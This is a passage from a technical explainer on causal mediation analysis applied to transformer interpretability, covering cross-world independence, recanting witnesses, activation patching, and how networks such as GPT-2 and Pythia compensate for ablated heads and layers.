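This assumption can fail even when all four conditions appear to hold, as Andrews and Didelez show, although textbook accounts often equate it with condition 4. In their example, the treatment is knee replacement, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a gene that damages the knee joint and also makes scarring after surgery more likely. Without surgery, the gene slows walking but causes no surgical scarring. With surgery, the artificial joint protects walking speed, but the gene lowers quality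 of life through scarring. The gene affects only one of the two variables under each treatment, so it doesn't confound their relationship within either group. But it affects both walking speed without surgery and quality of life with surgery, which the natural direct effect combines.

Andrews and Didelez simulated 327,680 versions of this example. With a continuous outcome, the bias reached about three standard deviations of the outcome's random noise. With a yes-or-no outcome, it was at most 0.04 in the settings they considered realistic, but this could still be large relative to the effect. In one case, the true direct effect was -0.055 and the formula gave -0.017. Without assuming cross-world independence, the same data were compatible with any direct effect from -0.424 to 0.566.

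Robins and colleagues describe a trial of a river blindness drug with the same structure. Outside the trial, people who readily accept medical care are more likely to take the drug. Inside it, researchers assign the drug, but these same people are more likely to accept a second medicine that protects their eyes from the drug's side effects. An analyst could randomize both trial membership and the drug, in four groups, and find no sign of confounding, but the formula could still give the wrong natural direct effect.

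### The recanting witness

Condition 4 fails for a different reason, one that depends only on which variables affect which others. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates this with AZT, an AIDS drug. AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics used to treat it. To work out how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT, a researcher would have to use two values of pneumonia at once, the value with AZT on the direct path to survival and the value without AZT on the path through antibiotics.

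Avin and colleagues call a variable in pneumonia's position a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. They prove that when there is a recanting witness, no collection of experiments determines the effect in general, even if researchers can set any variable to any value. Experiments do determine the effect when there is no recanting witness and no two variables share a hidden cause. In the same example, the path through painkillers is easier to handle because the headaches AZT causes affect survival only through painkillers. A researcher can therefore block that whole path without giving headaches two values.

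The proof uses two imaginary populations. In the first, the treatment changes the variable R from 0 to 1 in a third of people and from 1 to 0 in the rest. In the second, it changes R from 1 to 0 in a third of people and doesn't change it in the rest. In both populations, R is 1 in two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people. No randomized experiment can distinguish the two populations, because we observe each person's R either with treatment or without it. But an effect defined by using one of these values along one path and the other value along another path depends on how often each pair of values occurs in the same person.

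A recanting witness is a common cause of the mediator and the outcome that the treatment also affects. One mediator can be a recanting witness for another. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2019) note in *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* that cross-world independence fails when one mediator affects another, and that in most realistic studies researchers do not know whether the mediators affect one another.

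### Running the same prompt twice

Activation patching is a crossover trial. In noising, the baseline run is the first round and the patched clean run is the second. The first round cannot affect the second because running a prompt does not change the network's weights. So patching measures Y(a, M(a')) for that pair of prompts, and the researcher needs no independence assumptions. A feature of the prompts that acted like the gene in the knee example would not bias the measurement, since the same pair supplies both the mediator's value and the rest of the run.

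Activations can still be confounded. Suppose a property of the prompt has strength u, a head's output is M = u, and other components respond to the same property, so that the logit difference is Y = M + 2u. Regressing Y on M across many prompts gives a slope of 3, but patching M to be one unit higher on a given prompt raises Y by only 1. If u is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the baseline prompt, the total effect is 3, of which 1 goes through the head and 2 goes around it. The regression attributes all of it to the head. If the other components opposed the head instead, with Y = M - 2u, the regression would give a slope of -1, while patching would still give an effect of 1.

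Adding u to the regression would not help. M always equals u, so weights of 1 and 2 fit the data exactly as well as weights of 3 and 0. This is a failure of positivity, and it is inherent to networks. McGrath and colleagues describe a transformer as a causal model in which the prompt is the only outside input and everything else follows deterministically. If we control for the whole prompt, we remove all confounding, but each head then has only one possible value, so there is nothing to compare. If we control for less, such as the sentence template, the head's output varies again, but so do the confounders. Patching avoids this problem by giving the head a value it would not have had on that prompt.

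The four conditions come out as follows in a transformer when the prompt is the treatment:

| Condition | Recorded activations | Patching with paired prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Treatment and outcome | Holds if the researcher assigns the prompts | Holds, since the researcher chooses both prompts |
| 2. Treatment and mediator | Same as condition 1 | Same as condition 1 |
| 3. Mediator and outcome | Fails unless the analysis controls for the whole prompt, and then positivity fails | Not needed |
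| 4. No common cause that the treatment affects | Fails for almost every component | Not needed |

Confounding is therefore a serious problem when analysing recorded activations, but it does not explain why a patching estimate is smaller than a component's direct contribution.

### Every head has a recanting witness

Condition 4 fails because the residual stream carries each component's input past that component. When a researcher noises name mover 9.9, the head behaves as if the stream had its baseline value, while everything around it gets the clean value, which makes the stream a recanting witness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the architecture guarantees this for every mediator. The only debatable case is a first-layer head, where the shared input is just the prompt in vector form, so one could equally call it the treatment.

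Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this as a reason to suspect that the usual indirect effect does not isolate a component's own contribution. The theorem alone doesn't support that suspicion, because it limits what researchers can infer when they cannot observe both of a person's values of R. In a network, they can observe both by running both prompts. A recanting witness also doesn't imply that the mediator interacts with the rest of the system. In a purely linear network, every later head would still have a recanting witness, without any interaction.

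What the recanting witness does mean is that "the effect through this component" can refer to several things. Take two mediators L and X, where L affects X and both affect the outcome. In data on people, Zhou and Wodtke can estimate the effect that goes through X alone, but the paths L → Y and L → X → Y remain lumped together. With a network, a researcher can separate them:

1. Run the clean prompt and save X's output.
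2. Run the clean prompt again with L's output at its baseline value and X frozen at the saved output. The drop from the clean result is the effect along L → Y.
3. Run it once more with L at baseline and X free to respond. The drop now includes the path through X.

In the earlier example of a steady counterweight, where the first head writes 0.5 logits and the later head cancels 0.3 of them, the second step gives 0.5 and the third gives 0.2. Both values are correct for the first head, so a reported effect means little without its path. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them, then go through the MLP or bypass it. Over 12 layers, that makes 26^12, or roughly 95 quadrillion, paths from input to logits, without counting the different token positions.

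### Splitting the treatment instead

James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed a different solution to the cross-world problem in 2010, and Robins and colleagues develop it further. The solution splits the treatment into parts instead of intervening on the mediator. In their example, the treatment is smoking, the mediator is high blood pressure, and the outcome is a heart attack. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in a cigarette do not affect blood pressure. The natural direct effect of smoking is then the effect of a nicotine-free cigarette compared with no cigarette. This comparison does not require imagining one person under two treatments, and a trial can check the answer once such cigarettes exist. Effects defined this way are called separable effects.

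In its most detailed form, this approach gives every arrow leaving the treatment its own variable, which can be set separately. Robins and colleagues warn that a diagram with many such variables is unlikely to match anything a researcher understands about the real treatment. In a network, however, researchers can set these variables. Patching head 9.9 with its baseline output has the same effect as having only that head read the baseline stream while everything else reads the clean one. Path patching does the same for a chosen connection between two components.

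The split has to happen at the component's input. Dividing the prompt into two groups of words, as a manufacturer might separate nicotine from the rest of a cigarette, would not generally work. The method can predict the effect of a mixed treatment from ordinary data only if no variable responds directly to both parts, and attention starts to combine information from different words in the first layer. Also, while a person could smoke a nicotine-free cigarette, no text would give a single head input from a different prompt than its neighbours receive, so it is unclear whether the network ever normally reaches the resulting state.

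### A backup head is a further mediator

Backup heads complicate the interpretation of ablations, but they are not confounders. A confounder has to influence the variable whose effect it confounds, and a backup head cannot influence the head it backs up. For example, backup name mover 10.2 sits one layer after name mover 9.9. In a single forward pass, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so 10.2 can respond to 9.9 but cannot influence it. McGrath and colleagues use the same fact when they measure compensation, since an ablation can change only what lies downstream of it.

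Self-repair does not violate sequential ignorability in either set-up. When ablation is the treatment, head 10.2 is one of the mediators. When the prompt is the treatment and head 9.9 is the mediator, 10.2 lies on a path from 9.9 to the logits. In the earlier example of a head that writes 0.5 logits but whose ablation removes only 0.2, the 0.2 is not biased. Treating the later components as confounders and holding them fixed would only replace the total effect with the direct effect.

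A backup head can still confound the effect of a later component. Suppose we ablate head 9.9 and ask how much of the effect goes through 11.2, another backup. Head 10.2 responds to the ablation and can influence both 11.2 and the logits, so condition 4 fails for that question. Zhou and Wodtke describe the same problem in studies of people, where the treatment affects an earlier mediator that also confounds a later one. Patching can handle this case too, as long as the researcher specifies whether the path from 10.2 to 11.2 counts as part of the effect through 11.2.

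The guarantee about direction no longer holds when the model generates several tokens. Each new token becomes input for the next forward pass, so 10.2 at one token can influence 9.9 at the next. If the model also samples its tokens, two runs on the same prompt can differ for reasons unrelated to the patch. The researcher then has to use the same random draws in both runs or average over many draws.

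### Where confounding returns

The most obvious case is a data set of saved activations without the ability to rerun the model. An analyst then has the same problem as the researchers with the Klan experiment, and it is probably worse because so many components respond to the same features of a prompt. Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how an estimate would change if hidden common causes of a given strength linked the mediator and the outcome. Most such methods deal with ordinary confounding, and Andrews and Didelez knew of none for the kind in the knee example.

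Patching has a similar problem when two prompts differ in more than the intended feature. It correctly measures the effect of replacing one prompt with the other, but researchers usually want the effect of a feature, such as gender or the repetition of a name. For example, when Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", they introduced a male subject and removed an occupation. Any component that responds to occupations can contribute to the measured effect, and researchers cannot tell how much from this pair alone.

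For IOI, the choice of baseline prompt affects which heads appear to matter. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used three unrelated names as the baseline, induction head 5.5 ranked second among all 144 heads under noising. When the baseline only swapped the names, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26, because a name still occurred twice and the heads had no change in repetition to detect. The three-name baseline reveals these heads, but it changes the identity of the names as well as the repetition. A researcher could separate the two by using prompt pairs that change only one at a time, or by varying both independently across many pairs.

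Confounding also returns when a researcher's variables are coarser than the computation. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and accepted that layers were probably too coarse to capture everything relevant. Their measurements are still valid for layers. The risk is greater when a researcher summarizes a component in one number, or reasons from a three-box diagram instead of rerunning the network. Andrews and Didelez explain that an omitted variable becomes part of the error terms of the remaining variables. If it affects two of them, their errors are no longer independent, and cross-world independence can fail.

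The problem in the regression example can also occur inside a single head. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, m1 and m2, both equal to u, and Y = m1 + 2 × m2. A researcher who believes m1 is the signal of interest and patches only m1 measures an effect of 1. Patching the whole head gives 3, and so does regressing Y on m1. Two thirds of the head's effect goes through m2, but because the last two results match, the researcher might attribute all of it to m1.

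## How much of a lost contribution the network restores

The total effect of an ablation is often much smaller than the direct contribution it removes. Researchers measure this gap in the ablation-as-treatment set-up.

Write d_j for the direct contribution of component j to a chosen token's logit in the intact model, and d_j* for its direct contribution after a researcher ablates component c. Both use the normalization factor from the intact run. Then:

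Direct effect: DE = d_c* - d_c

Compensatory effect: CE = sum of (d_j* - d_j) over every component j downstream of c

Total effect: TE = logit* - logit = DE + CE + N

N is a remainder caused by the real ablated run having its own normalization factor. Zero ablation makes d_c* zero, so the direct effect is the negative of what the component wrote. Under resample ablation, the substituted output can also contribute, but its contribution averaged roughly zero in McGrath and colleagues' experiments.

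The compensatory effect comes from McGrath and colleagues. Rushing and Nanda use a subtraction instead:

self-repair = TE - DE

Their measure equals CE + N, so it counts normalization as part of the repair.

The same difference is the indirect effect of the ablation. A total effect that has the same sign as the direct effect but is smaller therefore implies an indirect effect of the opposite sign. For a head that writes 0.5 logits, the possibilities look like this:

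| DE | TE | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | Nothing downstream responds, or the responses cancel |
| -0.5 | -0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| -0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the ablation raises the logit |
| -0.5 | -0.8 | -0.3 | Breakage: later components needed the head |

Subtracting DE from TE gives the TIE of the ablation. McGrath and colleagues instead define the indirect effect as the PIE, the effect of keeping the component's own output intact while setting everything downstream to its post-ablation values. With the normalization factor fixed, the TIE and PIE are equal because the logit is a sum.

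A component can have a high repair score even if the intact output never contained its contribution. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy networks in which the output is y = x + f, and x normally equals the input u. In the first, f is always -x, which they call erasure. In the second, f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is ablated. In both networks, setting x to zero has a direct effect of -u and a total effect of zero, but the first outputs 0 with or without the ablation, while the second outputs u.

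### The knockout of the name movers

Wang and colleagues found compensation by accident. Most types of head in their IOI circuit had several copies, so they knocked out all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any others. When the logit difference fell by only 5%, they repeated path patching with those heads knocked out to see which heads were now writing the answer.

They kept eight of these as backup name movers, using a cut-off they acknowledge was arbitrary. A head had to affect the logit difference by more than 2% and not already belong to another group. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favors the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and head 9.7 lowers the logit of the name it attends to.

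The negative name movers also changed. Both suppressed the correct name less than before, and head 10.7 began to promote it. So in the first known case of self-repair, some heads began to promote the correct name while others suppressed it less.

A head may contribute more after a knockout without that change being what sustains the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on the IOI circuit by removing a primary set of heads, finding the heads whose own ablation then did more damage, and freezing those. The margin for the correct name fell sharply. The method also ranked documented backup heads above other heads 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Most of the evidence that identifies a backup head therefore seems to appear only after the primary heads are removed.

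### Whole layers in a larger model

It was unclear whether this was a quirk of one task in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter model with the architecture and training recipe of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated every attention and MLP layer in turn at the final token, replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They averaged over the 15 because a single replacement gave very noisy results.

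They then compared each layer's direct contribution before and after the ablation. In their first examples, ablating one attention layer made another, layer 20, contribute much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many late MLPs lowered the top token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

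Across all the prompts, the relation between direct and compensatory effects was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Explained variance measures how predictable the compensation is, not how large. It would be 100% even if the network restored exactly a tenth of every loss. McGrath and colleagues estimate that compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where the effects were strongest. The slope of the line was below one at every layer past 13, so ablations there still lowered the logit on average.

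The relation did not hold in the early layers or the last layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there was little direct contribution to restore. The last layers had few layers after them that could respond.

Attention layers produced much of the response to early ablations, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that stopped erasing part of the logit. As in the first toy network, much of the logit "restored" there had probably never reached the intact output, so the 70% is not the share of a layer's work that other layers can take over.

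The straight line is also consistent with more than one mechanism. A steady opposing effect would produce one, but so would a backup that replaces a fixed share of whatever is missing. The experiment used only complete ablations, so it could not show whether a partial ablation would produce a proportionate response. For this reason, Ahmad and colleagues, who argue that self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model, later varied the strength of the intervention.

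### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire attention layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on The Pile, a large collection of text used to train the Pythia models. They ran Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens, replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured the logit of the correct next token. They repeated the analysis on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

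Many late heads showed self-repair in every model family. Most heads have a substantial direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens, so the main comparison used, for each head, the 2% of tokens on which it pushed most strongly towards the right answer. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still produced a small but noticeable drop.

The repair varied too much between tokens for an average to describe it well. In Pythia-410M, the network could restore almost none of the same head's contribution on one token and all of it on another. Sometimes the repair was larger than the contribution it replaced, so the model did better without the head. Head 20.14 often had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. McGrath and colleagues had already seen similarly weak relations when ablating whole layers.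 Rushing and Nanda had expected ablating smaller components to give cleaner results, but they concluded that no simple rule, such as "the network restores 70% of what late heads write", could be right.

This makes it hard to correct an ablation score with a single multiplier. Dividing every measured drop by 0.3 would give the right answer for a head with exactly 70% repair, but would overstate the contribution of a head with less repair and understate that of a head with more. Rushing and Nanda point out that a researcher who only wants to know which heads belong in a circuit can tolerate a fair amount of repair, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Borderline heads are the most likely to be misclassified.

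### How normalization and individual neurons contribute

In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. No head or MLP comes after them, because this model runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization could be responsible. For such a head, Rushing and Nanda derive:

TE = (S/S* - 1) × logit + (S/S*) × DE

S is the normalization factor in the intact run, and S* is the factor after the ablation. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the ablation makes S/S* equal to 1.02. The total effect is 0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31, so the 2% change in scale restores 0.19 of the 0.5 logits removed.

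S* tends to be smaller than S because a head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. For one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, S* was smaller than S on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The choice of replacement therefore affects the measured repair, even if no later component responds.

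The often-quoted figure of 30% for normalization's part in self-repair is a share of the head's contribution, although Rushing and Nanda also describe it as a share of the repair. They divided the repair due to normalization by the head's direct effect on each token, limited each ratio to between 0 and 100%, and averaged the results. If a network restores 60% of a head's contribution and normalization restores 30% of it, normalization is responsible for half of the repair. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a rough indication, since the unlimited ratios were too extreme to average. They also note that the same 30% could arise if normalization repaired more than the whole contribution on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others.

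Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalization. The two results are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron towards its value on an opposite prompt, which need not shorten the stream. They also measured a difference between logits instead of a single logit, and normalization rescales whatever quantity is measured. In the example above, replacing the logit of 10 with GPT-2 small's average IOI logit difference of 3.56 would reduce the restored amount from 0.19 to about 0.06.

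Rushing and Nanda trace another part of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. These neurons, which are counterweights in the sense used earlier, write against the head's answer in the intact model and do so less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this effect anti-erasure. In more than 40% of cases in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of what head 30.8 had written.

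They give no overall share for anti-erasure, because small changes to the setup would have changed the result. In many cases a few neurons matched nearly all of the layer's repair, but this overstates how concentrated the response is. About 40% of the neurons changed noticeably, some helping the repair and some hurting it, so the largest helpful changes can add up to more than the net repair. The neurons involved also varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

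### What the direct contribution leaves out

All of these percentages are relative to the direct contribution, which leaves out everything a component does through later layers. The induction heads in the IOI circuit act at the second "John", while the model makes its prediction at the end of the sentence. A head's output at one position can reach another position only through later heads, so the direct effect of an induction head on the answer is zero by construction. If another head compensated for an ablated induction head, TE would be close to zero, DE would be zero, and the self-repair formula would show no repair.

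Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their work. It also affects how to interpret the Hydra effect, since layer 20 could be replacing both the lost logits and information that later layers use. McGrath and colleagues would have needed to ablate several layers together to find out.

Even for heads that write directly to the output, TE - DE is the net of downstream repair and downstream damage. Suppose ablating a head directly removes 0.5 logits, removes another 0.3 by depriving a later head of input, and leads a backup head to add 0.3. The formula gives zero self-repair, even though the backup head added 0.3 logits. It therefore underestimates repair whenever an ablation also causes damage downstream.

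Ahmad and colleagues add that direct contributions become less reliable the further a component is from the output. They suggest this is why earlier studies found compensation only in late layers. Their alternative is to patch the downstream component and measure the change in the output, which also captures the component's influence through later layers.

### Why a network would repair itself

No one ablates heads in normal use, so a mechanism that only repaired such damage would seem to waste parameters. Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part. The Hydra effect study found self-repair in a model trained without dropout or the related method of skipping whole layers at random, which rules out dropout as a general explanation. Dropout could still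 strengthen self-repair in models trained with it.

McGrath and colleagues proposed a replacement explanation, "natural dropout". If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that can work without that component will do better during training, even if nothing breaks after training. They present this as conjecture, and neither Rushing and Nanda nor Ahmad and colleagues set out to test it in their later studies of self-repair.

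The better-supported explanation is that much of what looks like repair is a by-product of other computations. Normalization is the clearest case, as it exists to control the scale of the residual stream. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a similar explanation for negative name mover 10.7. On ordinary text, this head detects words that earlier layers are about to repeat from the prompt and lowers their logits. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. If an ablation removes the head that was copying, 10.7 no longer has anything to suppress, and the missing suppression looks like repair.

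McDougall and colleagues knocked out the name movers and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise in components' contributions. They also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout. Gupta and colleagues found that suppression tends to grow during training along with middle layers' tendency to overshoot the final answer, which fits the by-product account but doesn't prove it.

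Copy suppression does not explain backup heads, which increase the answer's logit directly rather than suppressing it less. Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose that these heads reflect iterative inference, in which each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream. Under this hypothesis, several heads can copy the name, and the first to do so leaves a signal that stops later heads from copying it too. Ablating the first head removes that signal, so a later head copies the name.

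Rushing and Nanda have some evidence for this hypothesis. Backup name movers copy names on more general text, and they also do so in the IOI task when they receive the stream that the ordinary name movers read. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium back into its own input, the head wrote less, in proportion to the amount added. Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. They observed informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, and some circuits depend on a fixed chain of specialized heads. It would also be odd for such basic heads to go unrepaired if repair were a form of insurance, although a measure based on direct contributions could easily miss their repair.

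Layers also oppose one another when nothing is ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to partly oppose that of the layer before it. The pattern is absent before training and develops gradually during it. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer often switched from opposing that output to reinforcing it, much as in self-repair. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this.

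The explanation may be the shape of the gate function in gated MLPs, which many recent models use. Each neuron in these MLPs multiplies its input by a gate. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) points out that the usual gate functions dip slightly below zero, so a "closed" gate still lets through a small negative copy of the input. Across thousands of neurons, these negative copies shrink most of what the MLP reads. The shrinkage was no stronger for the previous layer's output than for that layer's output at a different token, which is hard to reconcile with selective rejection.

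Dam and Gopalakrishnan then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of the gate. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs rose from -0.184 to +0.021, but stayed at -0.170 in a control model with the normal gate. Negative values mean the outputs oppose each other. The altered model predicted text somewhat worse, so the leak may have some use, or the model may have needed longer to adapt.

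In a gated model, then, removing one layer's output can make the next layer write more in the same direction because of the shape of the gate function. Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not measure how much of a lost logit this restores. This gate effect cannot explain self-repair in GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M, because their MLPs have no gates. In those models, active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights dampen what earlier layers write instead.

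## Which components do the restoring, and the effect of model size

A repair score adds up every response downstream of an ablation, so it does not show how much of the repair came from components that now counteract the ablated one less and how much came from backup heads that took over. Researchers understand the first better, mostly because of work on copy suppression.

### How copy suppression works

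McDougall and colleagues traced how head 10.7 of GPT-2 small responds when earlier layers predict a token that already appeared in the text. The head reads the predicted token from the residual stream, attends back to its earlier occurrence, and writes an output that lowers the token's logit.

Both steps are visible in the head's weights. For 96% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. For 85%, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except these two steps, the head kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

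In the IOI task, the name movers' prediction triggers suppression by the negative heads. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal from the name movers to the negative heads with one from a prompt about unrelated names, the negative heads attended almost equally to the correct name and the repeated one. Ablating the name movers therefore removes both their support for the correct name and the suppression it triggers.

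Backup heads respond to the same signal as negative heads, but in the opposite direction. When a name mover copies a name, negative heads attend to that name more and backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name mover reverses both changes, so negative heads suppress the name less and backup heads copy it. The two types also seem to respond to different parts of the signal. Removing the direction for the correct name from the name movers' output changed most backup heads very little, so those heads must respond to something else in that output, but McDougall and colleagues could not identify what.

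Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a prediction, less of it remains for head 11.10 to suppress, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. A single ablation can therefore underestimate the effect of a suppressing head as well as that of a copying head.

### Dividing the repair among components

Gupta and colleagues split the repair on the IOI task with an accounting identity:

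H = D - R - B - N

- H, the output harm, is the fall in the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name.
- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose.
- R, the release, is the rise in the summed direct contribution of the copy-suppression heads, which is positive when they suppress less.
- B, the net backup response, is the summed change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs.
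- N is the part due to the final normalization.

This is the earlier equation TE = DE + CE + N, with the signs of TE and DE reversed and the compensatory effect (CE) split into R and B. It holds by construction, so only the sizes of the terms are informative.

Gupta and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. "Retrieval heads" is their term for heads that find and copy the answer. The network restored 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from release and 0.51 from the backup response, leaving 0.14 for normalization. The output harm was therefore D - 0.97.

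In the intact model, the suppressing heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41, so the ablation released more than three quarters of that suppression. Release usually cannot grow much beyond this, because a head can only remove the suppression it was already applying. It can add more only if it starts to promote the answer, as head 10.7 did in the original IOI knockout. The backup response has no such limit, and it restored at least twice as much as release when twenty or more heads were removed. Normalization never restored more than 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the harm once about 140 heads were removed.

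Without normalization, release makes up 39% of the repair in GPT-2 XL (0.32 of 0.83), the same share that McDougall and colleagues found for the negative heads in GPT-2 small. The match is probably a coincidence, since the share depends on how many heads the researcher removes.

The backup term is a remainder, so it includes the surviving retrieval heads and any MLP neurons that reduce their opposition, like the ones Rushing and Nanda found. It is also a net figure, in which harmful responses cancel helpful ones. The 0.51 logits therefore do not measure how much work idle heads took over.

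### Six Pythia models with the same deficit

Removing the top ten retrieval heads takes away between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the Pythia model. To compare models fairly, Gupta and colleagues removed heads step by step and interpolated to the point where each model had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. That loss is 10 to 13% of each model's intact logit difference, which ranges from 3.95 to 5.05 across the six models. All six also trained on the same data in the same order.

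Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, which left its output slightly better than before the damage. Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12, leaving a deficit of 0.38. Releasing suppression alone offset about 73% of the deficit in the smallest model and just over 10% in the largest. The smallest model had more suppression to release, with 1.1 logits (25% of its logit difference) when intact, compared with 0.2 logits (5%) in Pythia-12B.

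A second experiment used 2,000 new prompts and a deficit of about 0.8 logits. Gupta and colleagues chose the heads and the strength of the ablation beforehand on other prompts. All values are in logits:

| Model | Deficit (D) | Release (R) | Backup (B) | Normalization (N) | Harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | -0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | -0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | -0.226 |
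| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | -0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models restored the whole deficit or more, while the three larger ones restored less than half. This looks more like a step between 1.4B and 2.8B than a steady decline. The contribution of each channel also changes unevenly with size. Restoration came mostly from release in Pythia-410M, but almost entirely from the backup response in the 1B and 1.4B models. Between 1.4B and 2.8B, release grew while the backup response fell by three quarters. Less suppression can therefore explain the difference between the smallest and largest models, but not the step.

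Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot the answer and that late suppression corrects it. They converted the residual stream to logits after each layer and found that the logit difference peaked before the final layer and then fell in the four smaller models, but was highest at the final layer in the two largest. But the 1B and 1.4B models also overshoot, and they released almost nothing in the second experiment. The pattern also depends on the measure. When Gupta and colleagues compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the repeated name, all six models peaked at the final layer.

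The choice of suppressing heads may obscure release. Gupta and colleagues used two per model, although at 410M only one passed the threshold they applied elsewhere. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, also found that copy-suppression heads help Pythia models with the IOI task by lowering the logit of the repeated name, not the correct one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies heads that do this in the 160M, 410M and 1B models. If damage elsewhere weakened such a head, the logit difference would fall further, so a set that also included heads suppressing the correct name could show little net release even if each head changed a lot.

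The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of training. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly 730 per parameter at 410M and 25 at 12B. The larger models may repair less because they are larger or because they were trained on fewer tokens per parameter. With one training run per size, we cannot tell which, and the published error bars cover only variation between prompts.

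### Preventing the responses

A model can have useful backup heads even when its net backup response is small. Gupta and colleagues tested this by repeating the ablation while holding the most responsive heads at their clean outputs at the answer position. Holding 34 heads in Pythia-12B increased the harm by about 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all the eligible attention heads had been only 0.07. This large model therefore does have protective heads. Harmful changes in other heads may cancel much of their contribution, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

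They then held the suppressing heads at their clean outputs as well. In the three largest models, the harm exceeded the original deficit, reaching 1.77 logits at 2.8B after a direct loss of 0.89. So the ablation did further damage downstream, which the protective responses had partly hidden. This supports the earlier point that a repair score measures repair minus breakage.

The strangest results are for Pythia-1B, where a single backup head accounted for at least 90% of the positive attention response, but preventing it from responding caused a loss of only 0.10 logits. Preventing the two suppressing heads from responding as well caused a further loss of 0.94 logits. One possible explanation is that the channels substitute for each other. When the backup head writes the correct name, the suppressing heads continue to suppress it as before. When the backup head cannot respond, they suppress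 less, which makes up for the loss instead. Gupta and colleagues did not test this, but it would mean that a channel can contribute nothing in an ordinary ablation and still be able to restore most of the loss when another channel is blocked.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a similar test in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers raised the direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, while the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the backup heads at their intact outputs then lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, about half of their 1.11-logit increase. Other components presumably compensated for the rest.

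Two controls in the same study make it unlikely that this is a general reaction to damage. With normalization frozen, the backup heads' importance still grew about 80% as much. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads at similar depth, causing similar damage, the method no longer picked out the backup heads.

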